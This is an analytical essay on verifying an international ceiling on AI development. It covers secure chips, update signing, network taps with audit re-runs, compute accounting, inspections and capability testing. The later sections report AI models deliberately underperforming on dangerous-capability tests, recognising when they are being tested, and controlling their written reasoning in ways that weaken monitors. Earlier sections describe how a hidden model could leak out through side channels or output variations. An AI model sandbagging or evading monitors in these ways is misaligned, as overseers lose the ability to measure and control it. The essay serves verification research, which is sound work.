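| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

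New enclosures every five years or so would help only if they did not repeat the old weaknesses. Even then, attackers would keep their experience and equipment.

A slow attack can still be useful. A team that opened one chip a day would need 274 years to open 100,000. But if better algorithms cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, 410 would be enough after five years, and the same team could open them in about 14 months. Inspectors would therefore also want independent evidence, such as data from network taps.

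### Who may change the rules

Treaty members would need updates to fix security flaws and to lower the operation limit. Anyone who could install such updates alone could also remove the limit or shut down another country's chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that devices accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. If three of five parties had to sign, two could refuse or disappear without blocking updates, and a thief with two stolen keys could not approve one.

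Choosing k, the number of key holders who must approve an update, is harder when two rivals own most of the chips. Giving each a veto would let either block an urgent repair, but without vetoes each would fear that the other might persuade enough smaller states to approve a hostile update. Over decades, governments would also change and some would leave the treaty. Updates could change the list of key holders to reflect this, but a majority could use that power to exclude an opponent.

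An owner could also ignore an unwelcome update. To prevent this, the devices could require a fresh license every few months and disable the chip if its software was out of date. But a government could then shut down a rival's data centers by withholding licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic mode that nobody could revoke, in which chips could always run, but only at reduced speed. However, nobody could fix a security flaw in this mode without the owner's cooperation.

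### When signatures stop being safe

Every report and update depends on signatures that outsiders cannot forge. Widely used signature methods have failed before, and a permanent treaty would have to survive many such failures. Many digital signatures once relied on MD5, a hashing method from the early 1990s. In 2004 researchers showed how to make two files with the same MD5 hash, so that a signature on one would also fit the other. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used this weakness to forge a Microsoft signature and pass off their program as a Windows update. In 2017 researchers produced two files with the same hash under SHA-1, a stronger method.

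Quantum computers could break many of today's digital signatures. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published standards for signatures designed to resist quantum attacks. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for FlexHEG, but those might also need replacing during a fifty-year treaty.

Replacing a signature scheme is harder on a sealed chip than on a website. The chip needs enough memory and computing power for the new scheme, and the code that checks updates must be replaceable too. Manufacturers often build the first part of that code into the hardware, so updates can't change it.

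The replacement also has to arrive while the old scheme is still secure, because the chip uses the old scheme to check the update. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, the chip will accept malicious updates as well as genuine ones. Designers could gain time by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

Old reports would also need protection. If someone learned in 2045 to forge the signatures used in 2030, a government accused of a violation in 2030 could produce a false report from that year and claim that the inspectors' copy was the forgery. Inspectors could prevent this by giving several governments dated copies of every report as it arrived, and by signing the archive again whenever they adopted a new signature scheme.

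## Inspected data centers

Inspectors could also monitor a data center as a whole instead of its individual chips. Data enters and leaves a data center over a limited number of cables, so a few devices on those cables can cover thousands of chips, including older ones that will never have their own reporting device. The aim is to confirm that a declared data center did the work its owner reported and nothing else, without reading customers' messages, company code or military data.

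### Evidence that keeps its contents secret

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) describes a scheme that combines simple verification hardware at each site with a neutral data center that the treaty's members build, maintain and guard together.

The hardware at the site computes a hash of the data passing through and sends only this short code, called a commitment, to the inspectors, who cannot reconstruct the data from it. If they later request the data, the owner sends it to the neutral data center. Any substituted data would not match the hash. Programs that both sides have approved then check the data against the treaty's rules and report only the result.

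The commitments could come from security features that leading AI chips already have, or from separate devices on the network cables. A treaty could use both, so that a violator would have to defeat two unrelated systems. Harack and colleagues expect that putting new features into enough chips would take engineers several years, but that building and deploying devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in an older factory.

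The scheme rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that algorithms improve quickly, that training works almost as well across scattered sites as in one place, and that the treaty covers even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

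### One request, from tap to re-run

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network tap for this job. Suppose a customer asks a declared model a question and gets an answer of 120 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A second customer's answer has 70 tokens. The check would go like this:

1. The first request arrives encrypted. The data center's gateway decrypts it and passes it through the tap on its way to the AI chips.
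2. The tap overwrites the parts of each packet (a unit of network traffic) that could easily carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little as possible.
3. The answer comes back through the tap, one token per packet. The tap computes one hash for every 150 packets, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second.
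4. The tap sends the hash to the inspectors. The owner gets a copy and recomputes it, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The owner stores both requests and both answers, with a note of which parts belong to which hash.
6. Months later, the inspectors pick that hash at random, and the owner loads the stored records into a set of isolated auditing computers.
7. These computers recompute the hash from the records. If it matches, they run the declared model on the two requests and compare the new answers with the old ones.
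8. The inspectors learn whether the check passed, but never see the questions or answers.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes different responses to several kinds of failed check. An owner who cannot produce records that match the hash fails outright. If the records match but the new answers differ, the owner may have lied about the work, or a technical problem may have caused the difference. If the auditing computers produce conflicting results, they release no result, and the conflict triggers an investigation.

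Cankaya would put the auditing computers in a sealed room at the owner's site, so that confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The room would hold at least three sets, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A single neutral data center would be easier to guard than hundreds of sealed rooms, but owners would have to send their data there.

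Both sides also have to trust the tap. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The tap avoids this problem by letting each side check the other's electronics from outside. The main parts both sides have to trust are pieces of glass that split a beam of light in two, and either side can examine the glass under a microscope. When the tap needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the tap combines them, so neither side controls the result.

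The number of packets in each hash affects privacy. If a hash covered a single token, inspectors could identify the token by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens that a typical model uses and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that grouping 100 packets removes this risk. Very large groups make auditing harder, since an auditor checking a hash that covered a month of traffic would have to re-run the whole month.

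The owner must keep everything that went into the hashes. For 100,000 chips answering customers at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and a more efficient format could reduce the storage cost by several orders of magnitude. Without it, storing twenty years of records would cost about €450 million at the same prices, before replacing worn-out drives.

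Old records could be especially valuable under a permanent ceiling, because inspectors could examine them again with better software. A violator in 2030 would have to disguise the records well enough to escape detection by the auditing software of 2045. But to rerun the recorded computations, inspectors would need working chips from 2030 or software that imitates them exactly.

### What a tap at the boundary misses

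The tap captures only traffic that enters or leaves the building. During training, most traffic stays inside, where chips exchange updates with one another. An owner could therefore train a forbidden model without sending much through the tap. The design is meant to stop the owner from getting the results out.

An inspected data center would be much better at containing a stolen or forbidden model than at containing the model's discoveries. Cankaya thinks leaks through physical side channels, such as radio signals and power lines, can realistically be held below a few kilobits a second but not eliminated. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same leak would carry roughly 11 megabytes a day, as much text as ten long novels, and a hidden model that had found a better training method could describe it in far less text than that.

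The answers sent to customers leave a larger gap, because a dishonest owner could hide information in small variations in the model's output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips fully occupied, the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Most of this gap would close if auditors could reproduce every answer exactly.

Taps on the cables between the chips would catch more, but those cables carry far more data. Cankaya suggests either drawing the monitored boundary around the whole cluster used for a training run or recording only random samples of the internal traffic.

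*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a simpler design that would not re-run anything. It would limit the network traffic to each group of chips to a level that is enough for answering customers but too low for efficient frontier training. Customers' requests would go to randomly chosen groups, which would make it harder to use the groups together for training. Training a model larger than today's largest would then be extremely inefficient. The design is less useful if the ceiling is well below today's frontier, since a model of forbidden capability might fit within one group of chips.

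### Why an honest re-run may differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

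AI chips add billions of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on how many customers' requests they process together. A different order can change the result slightly because of rounding, and this sometimes leads the model to choose a different token. Each token influences the ones after it, so the rest of the answer may then change completely.

Auditors could accept small differences and use statistics to judge whether the declared model probably produced the answer. But any tolerance gives a dishonest owner room to hide information, so Cankaya wants exact matches. These would require the owner to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the model was divided among the chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

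Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small open model this way, but the software is still slow. Cankaya and colleagues say that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a frontier model's output reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed. Exact matching therefore looks achievable when a model is answering customers. Training uses many more chips for much longer, and nobody appears to have demonstrated an exact re-run of a frontier training run for treaty verification.

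### How many checks are enough

Re-running everything in the owner's log would take about as many chips as the data center has, so auditors would re-run a random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, and a check always recognizes a false entry, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

Unlike chips, log entries can differ enormously in size. Suppose a log has a million entries, and one of them disguises a training run that took up 10% of the site's chip time. A random sample of 300 entries has a 0.03% chance of including it. If auditors instead pick 300 random moments of chip time and ask the owner which entry accounts for each, they are almost certain to sample the disguised run.

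If checks are chosen by chip time, the number needed depends on the share of declared compute that a violation uses. The table assumes that 20 million declared H100e run all year at 40% of peak speed and that checks never miss a false entry.

| Hidden training run (operations) | Share of the year's declared compute | Checks a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.0004% | 760,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.004% | 76,000 |
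| 10²⁶ | 0.04% | 7,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.4% | 760 |

76,000 checks a year, spread over 500 large data centers, would be about 150 per site. They could also catch a run before it finishes. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s lasts about a month, and auditors who checked new work immediately would have an even chance of catching it within the first week. If they waited months to request records in order to protect the owner's secrets, the run would end long before they found it.

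Cankaya points out that secrecy puts the violator at a disadvantage. An open attacker can keep trying after each failure, but a state that wants to remain a respected treaty member has to avoid detection in every check. A moderate chance of being caught may therefore deter it if the consequences are serious.

If 0.1% of honest re-runs failed for technical reasons, 76,000 checks a year would produce about 76 false alarms. Auditors could identify many of these as faults by checking the work the same chips did just before and after. A damaged memory cell might spoil one answer, while a hidden training run would leave false entries for days or weeks.

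Auditors might eventually need no access to the records if companies can supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, auditors of a 200,000-chip company could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of its answers broke the rules. Cankaya calculates that proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as much computation. These methods do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so Cankaya treats them as a backup.

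### Accounting for the chips' time

A log can be incomplete even if every entry in it is true. Compute accounting detects omissions by checking that the reported hours add up to the expected total.

For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If the owner reports 4.6 million chip-hours serving customers, 1.6 million training a permitted model and 0.5 million idle or under repair, 0.5 million remain unexplained, equivalent to about 700 chips working all month. Those chips could perform roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, not far below the lowest limit in the treaty proposals.

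A clever owner would avoid such a gap by exaggerating how long the permitted work took. If the chips could answer customers twice as fast as the owner claimed, 2.3 million of the reported hours would be free for other work, enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Exact re-running also helps detect this. Chips usually work faster when they process more requests together, and a different batch size leaves slightly different rounding errors. If the owner misreported the batch size, the re-run answers would not match the originals. Auditors could also time the same work on the same type of chip.

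Over decades, software improvements would complicate this comparison. An owner who found a faster way to do the same arithmetic in the same order could keep it secret and have spare capacity that auditors did not know about. Auditors would have to keep looking for such improvements themselves and adjust their estimates of what the chips could do.

Idle chips need a separate check. Power meters can show that a chip is off. For chips that stay on, Cankaya proposes filling the memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A chip that returns the correct pieces in time has no room left for a hidden model. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours if it included their disks.

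### Disclosures by companies

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler version that companies could begin without a treaty. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Auditors would have to confirm both that the compute they can see is used as reported and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on such verification, because a company could otherwise break the limit using chips that nobody was monitoring.

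Companies already publish a little of this information. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the filing breaks down the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. This breakdown gives investors a rough idea of the company's priorities, but auditors would need to know what individual chips did.

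*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the necessary records. A company would log every job with its chip type, chip-hours, owner, purpose, and the model or data involved. AI programs and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, the estimated error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not advancing capabilities. In the paper's illustrative example, 64% of compute goes to research that advances capabilities, 19% serves customers, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to safety filters and other research.

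Dean and Larsen say this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. When they reposted the proposal the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of that size might be acceptable for the cap they consider, which limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. If 6% of the compute escaped the auditors, the true share might be 21%, still far below the 64% in the example. The error would be a bigger problem for a capability ceiling, because a single forbidden training run could fit within the compute the auditors missed.

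The table converts several error rates into numbers of chips, again with 20 million declared H100e. The last two columns assume all the misused chips could work together at 40% of peak speed.

| Error in the disclosures | H100e | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 million | 6 hours | 24 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 35 hours | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years |

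A 6% uncertainty about declared chips amounts to 1.2 million H100e. That is twelve times the size of a hidden data center with 100,000 H100e, and slightly more than the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect a search to miss. *AI 2040* assumes 200 million H100e for 2029. A 6% error would then be 12 million, eight times the scenario's median estimate for a covert Chinese project. A state might therefore find it easier to misuse declared chips than to hide undeclared ones.

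The comparison exaggerates what one violator could do, because the 20 million chips belong to many companies in several countries. At a single site of 100,000 chips, the error would be 6,000 chips, which would take about seven weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations and 13 years to perform 10²⁷. But Cankaya assumes that a government might collude with all its domestic companies, which would let it combine the errors at many sites.

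### Inspectors, cameras and seals

All these methods fail if the owner can run a cable around the tap or carry a disk out of the building, so people have to inspect the site. In Cankaya's plan, monitors would continuously record who enters and which machines they touch, and would also watch the taps' cables and the area around the building. Sensors would check for unusual radio signals and sounds, and send the inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would occasionally examine a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and seals closely.

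Seals and cameras help, but Cankaya doubts that they can soon rule out tampering by a capable state, and would add vetted guards. An owner could secretly practice an attack on a copy of the system, as with sealed chips, but the real attack would have to get past every layer of security at once.

The number of inspectors and guards needed depends mainly on the number of sites. If teams of four spent three days a month at each of the 500 or so data centers above 10 megawatts, and each inspector worked 200 days a year, 360 inspectors would be needed. Keeping two guards at each site around the clock would require about 5,000 people, since it takes roughly five to fill one post continuously. If the same chips were spread over 20,000 sites with 1,000 H100e each, guarding them would require 200,000 people. A treaty could reduce these numbers by requiring owners to consolidate their chips at fewer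 sites.

Governments can send human inspectors much sooner than they can finish new hardware. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors alongside the technical system but would not let an agreement depend on them, because people can be unreliable and create security risks. Inspectors who are allowed to look inside a rack could use that access to spy. Cankaya suggests that owners could insist on teams with varied backgrounds, whose members would watch one another.

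Military data centers are the hardest to inspect. If a treaty exempted them, every state would have a lawful place to exceed the ceiling. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors could visit the chips without seeing that equipment. They also want researchers to study containerized data centers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. The army would then worry less that inspectors were listing targets, but the inspectors would have to rely on remote monitoring after the move.

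Companies have different worries, mainly about their models, training methods and customers' data. Automated checks suit them better than visits, because a program can run in a sealed room, return a one-word result, and then have its memory wiped. The program also needs checking, since inspectors could disguise a search for trade secrets as a compliance test. Harack and colleagues recommend developing ways to show that a secret test does only what its developers claim. Each side would still want to keep some tests secret so that the other could not prepare for them.

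### A joint proposal from China and the West

China and the United States would both have to trust the equipment, so they have a reason to design it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that the other side can check. Twelve Chinese and Western authors wrote the paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026.

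Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors' visits seem to belong to the first, cryptographic evidence to the second, and monitored hardware to the third. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They address shared safety commitments in general, not a permanent ceiling. They say some methods are more mature than others, and that finding practical ones will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

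Some Chinese experts also independently support the technical approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold these records, and that cryptography can prove what happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This is close to the principle behind the taps, but it does not show that the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors install them.

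### What exists at the end of 2026

No one has yet built the whole system. Its simplest parts are ordinary commercial products. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic for regulators. Other parts exist only as early experiments or designs.

| Part | State of development | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and ordinary taps | In commercial use | Testing on the fastest cables inside AI clusters |
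| Tap that also removes hidden messages | Designed; researchers have built a related device from a network switch | A version secure enough for rival states |
| Exact re-running of answers | Works for a small model | Faster software, larger models and training |
| Clearing and checking memory | First experiments | Tests against a determined cheat |
| Neutral data center or sealed auditing rooms | Designed | Construction, security and agreement on who runs them |

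Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their tap in a few months, with parts that cost less than the engineers' time. A demonstration with one server would not show that the system could withstand a state's attempts to defeat it at 500 sites. Cankaya's goal is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Harack and colleagues say it is still an open question how difficult it would be to install network devices on a large scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

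The engineering company Amodo Design is working on several of the missing parts, including taps, power monitors and ways to prove that a machine has erased its memory. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, it asks governments and companies to say which claims they most want to verify, because some tools can check only one claim. Verifying a ceiling would require one tool to show which model was running and whether it had passed its tests, and another to show whether training had followed the approved code and data.

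*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Inspectors and satellites could confirm that they stayed off. The tools that would let them restart for permitted work are unfinished.

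## Hidden capability inside a known developer

Suppose inspectors have found every chip a company owns and know what each one has been doing. They may still not know how capable the company's models are. An audit of the workloads can show which model ran and for how long, but not everything that model is able to do. A company could exceed a ceiling at a fully declared site in any of these ways:

- It keeps a model that is stronger than anything it sells and never submits it for testing.
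- It submits the model, but the tests bring out less than the model can do.
- The model passes fairly, and the company later strengthens it with tools, extra running time or further training.

### What training compute reveals

Outsiders often judge a model's capability by estimating how much computation went into training it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the US developer Anthropic, published figures on 4 December that undermine this method. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

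A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The loosest limit in the treaty proposals, 10²⁷ operations, would have permitted most of the year's Claude models, which used at most a tenth of that. State laws in California and New York set the threshold for developers' extra safety duties at 10²⁶, so they could also fail to cover some very strong models.

Outsiders guess training compute badly partly because developers keep the real figures secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that disclosure had a competitive downside. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the disclosure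 more credible, since a company would gain little by inventing figures that support stricter regulation of itself.

The consequences for a treaty depend on the word "most". In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶.

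Compute still helps show who could have built a strong model. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. But Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶, even with no restriction on its research. Two companies with the same chips and training totals could then have models of very different strength, and only tests would show which was above the ceiling.

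### Models kept in-house

Anthropic's charts also included three unreleased models, scored on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to 机器之心, they scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale in early December, scored 179.4. So by September, Anthropic had a model that outscored everything it would release in the next two months.

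The November model was 6.9 points ahead. Anthropic's best released model had improved by 9.5 points between June and November, so the lead was equal to between three and four months of progress at that rate. AI Futures Project guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, which puts Anthropic's lead at the lower end of that range.

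OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in previous years. For about nine months, outsiders could test the released models but could not see how sharply the underlying trend had changed.

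None of this was cheating. Companies have ordinary reasons to hold a model back, such as unfinished safety work or the cost of serving it to customers. Under a ceiling, an inspected company would have trouble running an unreported model, because doing so would leave a gap or a false entry in the logs. The more likely problem is a reported model that nobody outside the company has examined properly.

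Inspectors would therefore need to work inside the company. The fullest trial of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and involved about fifteen interviews with staff and access to internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use.

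METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later progress look faster than it was. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not fully separate a change in capability from a change in how well the scores measured it.

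The assessment took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, visiting twenty developers four times a year would take fewer than 50 full-time staff, so a shortage of qualified people need not be the main obstacle. Secrecy may be a bigger one. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers had to trust the judgment of METR's staff, who had seen that evidence. A rival government would find that much harder than METR's usual readers do.

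The same visit produced a possible example of detection lag. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, it still had not established whether the models had crossed it.

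Anthropic's public wording had also been firmer than its private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two was plausible. The difference is small, but it would have been decisive under a treaty with a hard limit at two.

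### Tests that bring out too little

A test result gives a lower limit on a model's capability, because a model may fail from poor instructions, missing tools or too little time rather than a lack of ability. To enforce a ceiling, inspectors need an upper limit, so they have to show that the model would have failed even with the best help available.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) defines the level of elicitation as the improvement that comes from better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software that lets a model act over many steps). It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. A treaty would have to specify the high level, since a violator would put at least as much effort into using the model as inspectors put into testing it.

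Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's charts put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so some of the gap may come from the setup rather than the models.

Testers are also running out of tests hard enough for the most capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. A fixed ceiling would make it easier to supply tests, because they would not have to keep getting harder as models improved. Testers would need plenty of tasks slightly above the ceiling, and new ones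 each year in case old ones had leaked into the training data.

A harder problem arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) cites experiments by Apollo Research in which models sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is unable to do a task or is not trying.

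Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behavior on four models that had gone through the later stages of training together. Scores improved with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary because some of the good behavior may have been a response to the audit. The audits measured behavior rather than capability, but test awareness would cast the same doubt on the results of a capability test.

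Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This evidence may be becoming less reliable. Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining improves, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That is reasonable for a company checking its own systems, but inspectors under a ceiling would have to use monitors below it.

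Inspectors could rely less on the model's cooperation by training a copy of it on the relevant tasks. If a little training raised the score a lot, the model probably had the ability before the training. The company would have to allow this, and the work would have to be done in a secure room because the copy would be the company's most valuable property.

### The chance of noticing

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how testers notice that a system has crossed a threshold. They place capability on a single scale and assume that no test detects an ability the system lacks. The testers' performance then depends on how sensitive their tests are just above the threshold.

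If a system is x units above the threshold and the tests have sensitivity k in that range, the chance that the testers have noticed is 1 − e^(−kx). Sensitivity rises when testers put more effort into that range and falls when tasks become harder to design or the system underperforms.

The illustration has a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and a system that advances one unit per period. Sensitivities of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak tests reproduce its results. The average detection lag is half a period with strong tests and one and a half periods with weak tests. With weak tests, there is also an 8% chance that the testers still haven't noticed when the system reaches the top of the scale.

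They then suppose that the evaluators run out of money for difficult tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 at one unit above the threshold and beyond. This hardly affects the strong testers, who have usually detected the crossing by then. The weak testers' chance of never detecting it rises to about 40%.

| Units above the threshold | Noticed with strong tests (k = 2) | With weak tests (k = 0.5) | With weak tests that thin out after one unit |
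|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 59% |

The lag is a distance on the capability scale, so its length in months depends on the speed of progress. With strong tests, the average lag is six months if capability takes a year to rise by one unit, and one month if it takes two months. In both cases, the system is equally far past the threshold by the time anyone notices.

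Under a permanent ceiling, a cautious violator might take a model 0.2 units above the limit and stop there, a case that Bova and colleagues do not discuss. Strong tests would have a 33% chance of catching it. Repeating them for thirty years would not raise that chance, because the researchers assume that the same tests keep giving the same results. Inspectors would need new tests, independent of the old ones, aimed just above the ceiling. Six such sets, each with a 33% chance, would together have about a 91% chance of catching the violation.

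Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate, so the numbers are illustrative. The model leaves out false alarms. They also warn that people may explain away a correct warning when a deadline is close, in which case a short detection lag does little good.

A follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), replaces some of the invented numbers with data. It measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half its attempts. This length was doubling about every seven months. Doubling a test task's length also roughly doubled the cost of running it, so a two-week task would cost about 290 times as much as a one-hour task. Testers short of money would drop the longest tasks first, which are the ones closest to the threshold.

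Bova simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the threshold set at tasks that take about two weeks. When testers added up weighted scores, as most do now, budget cuts made them notice the crossing late or sometimes not at all. When they instead fitted a curve to the results to estimate the longest task the system could handle, they noticed on time even after large cuts. Better statistics can therefore replace some expensive tests. But the simulated systems always perform at their full ability, so the result doesn't show that this method would work on systems that underperform on purpose.

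### Permitted models made stronger later

Even a perfect test measures a model's capability only at the time of testing. OpenAI's models show how much capability can change afterward without another round of pretraining. The table gives each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
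|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, mostly because of reinforcement learning, while the loss barely changed. At the pace of Anthropic's released models in mid-2026, a 22-point gain would take nearly a year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

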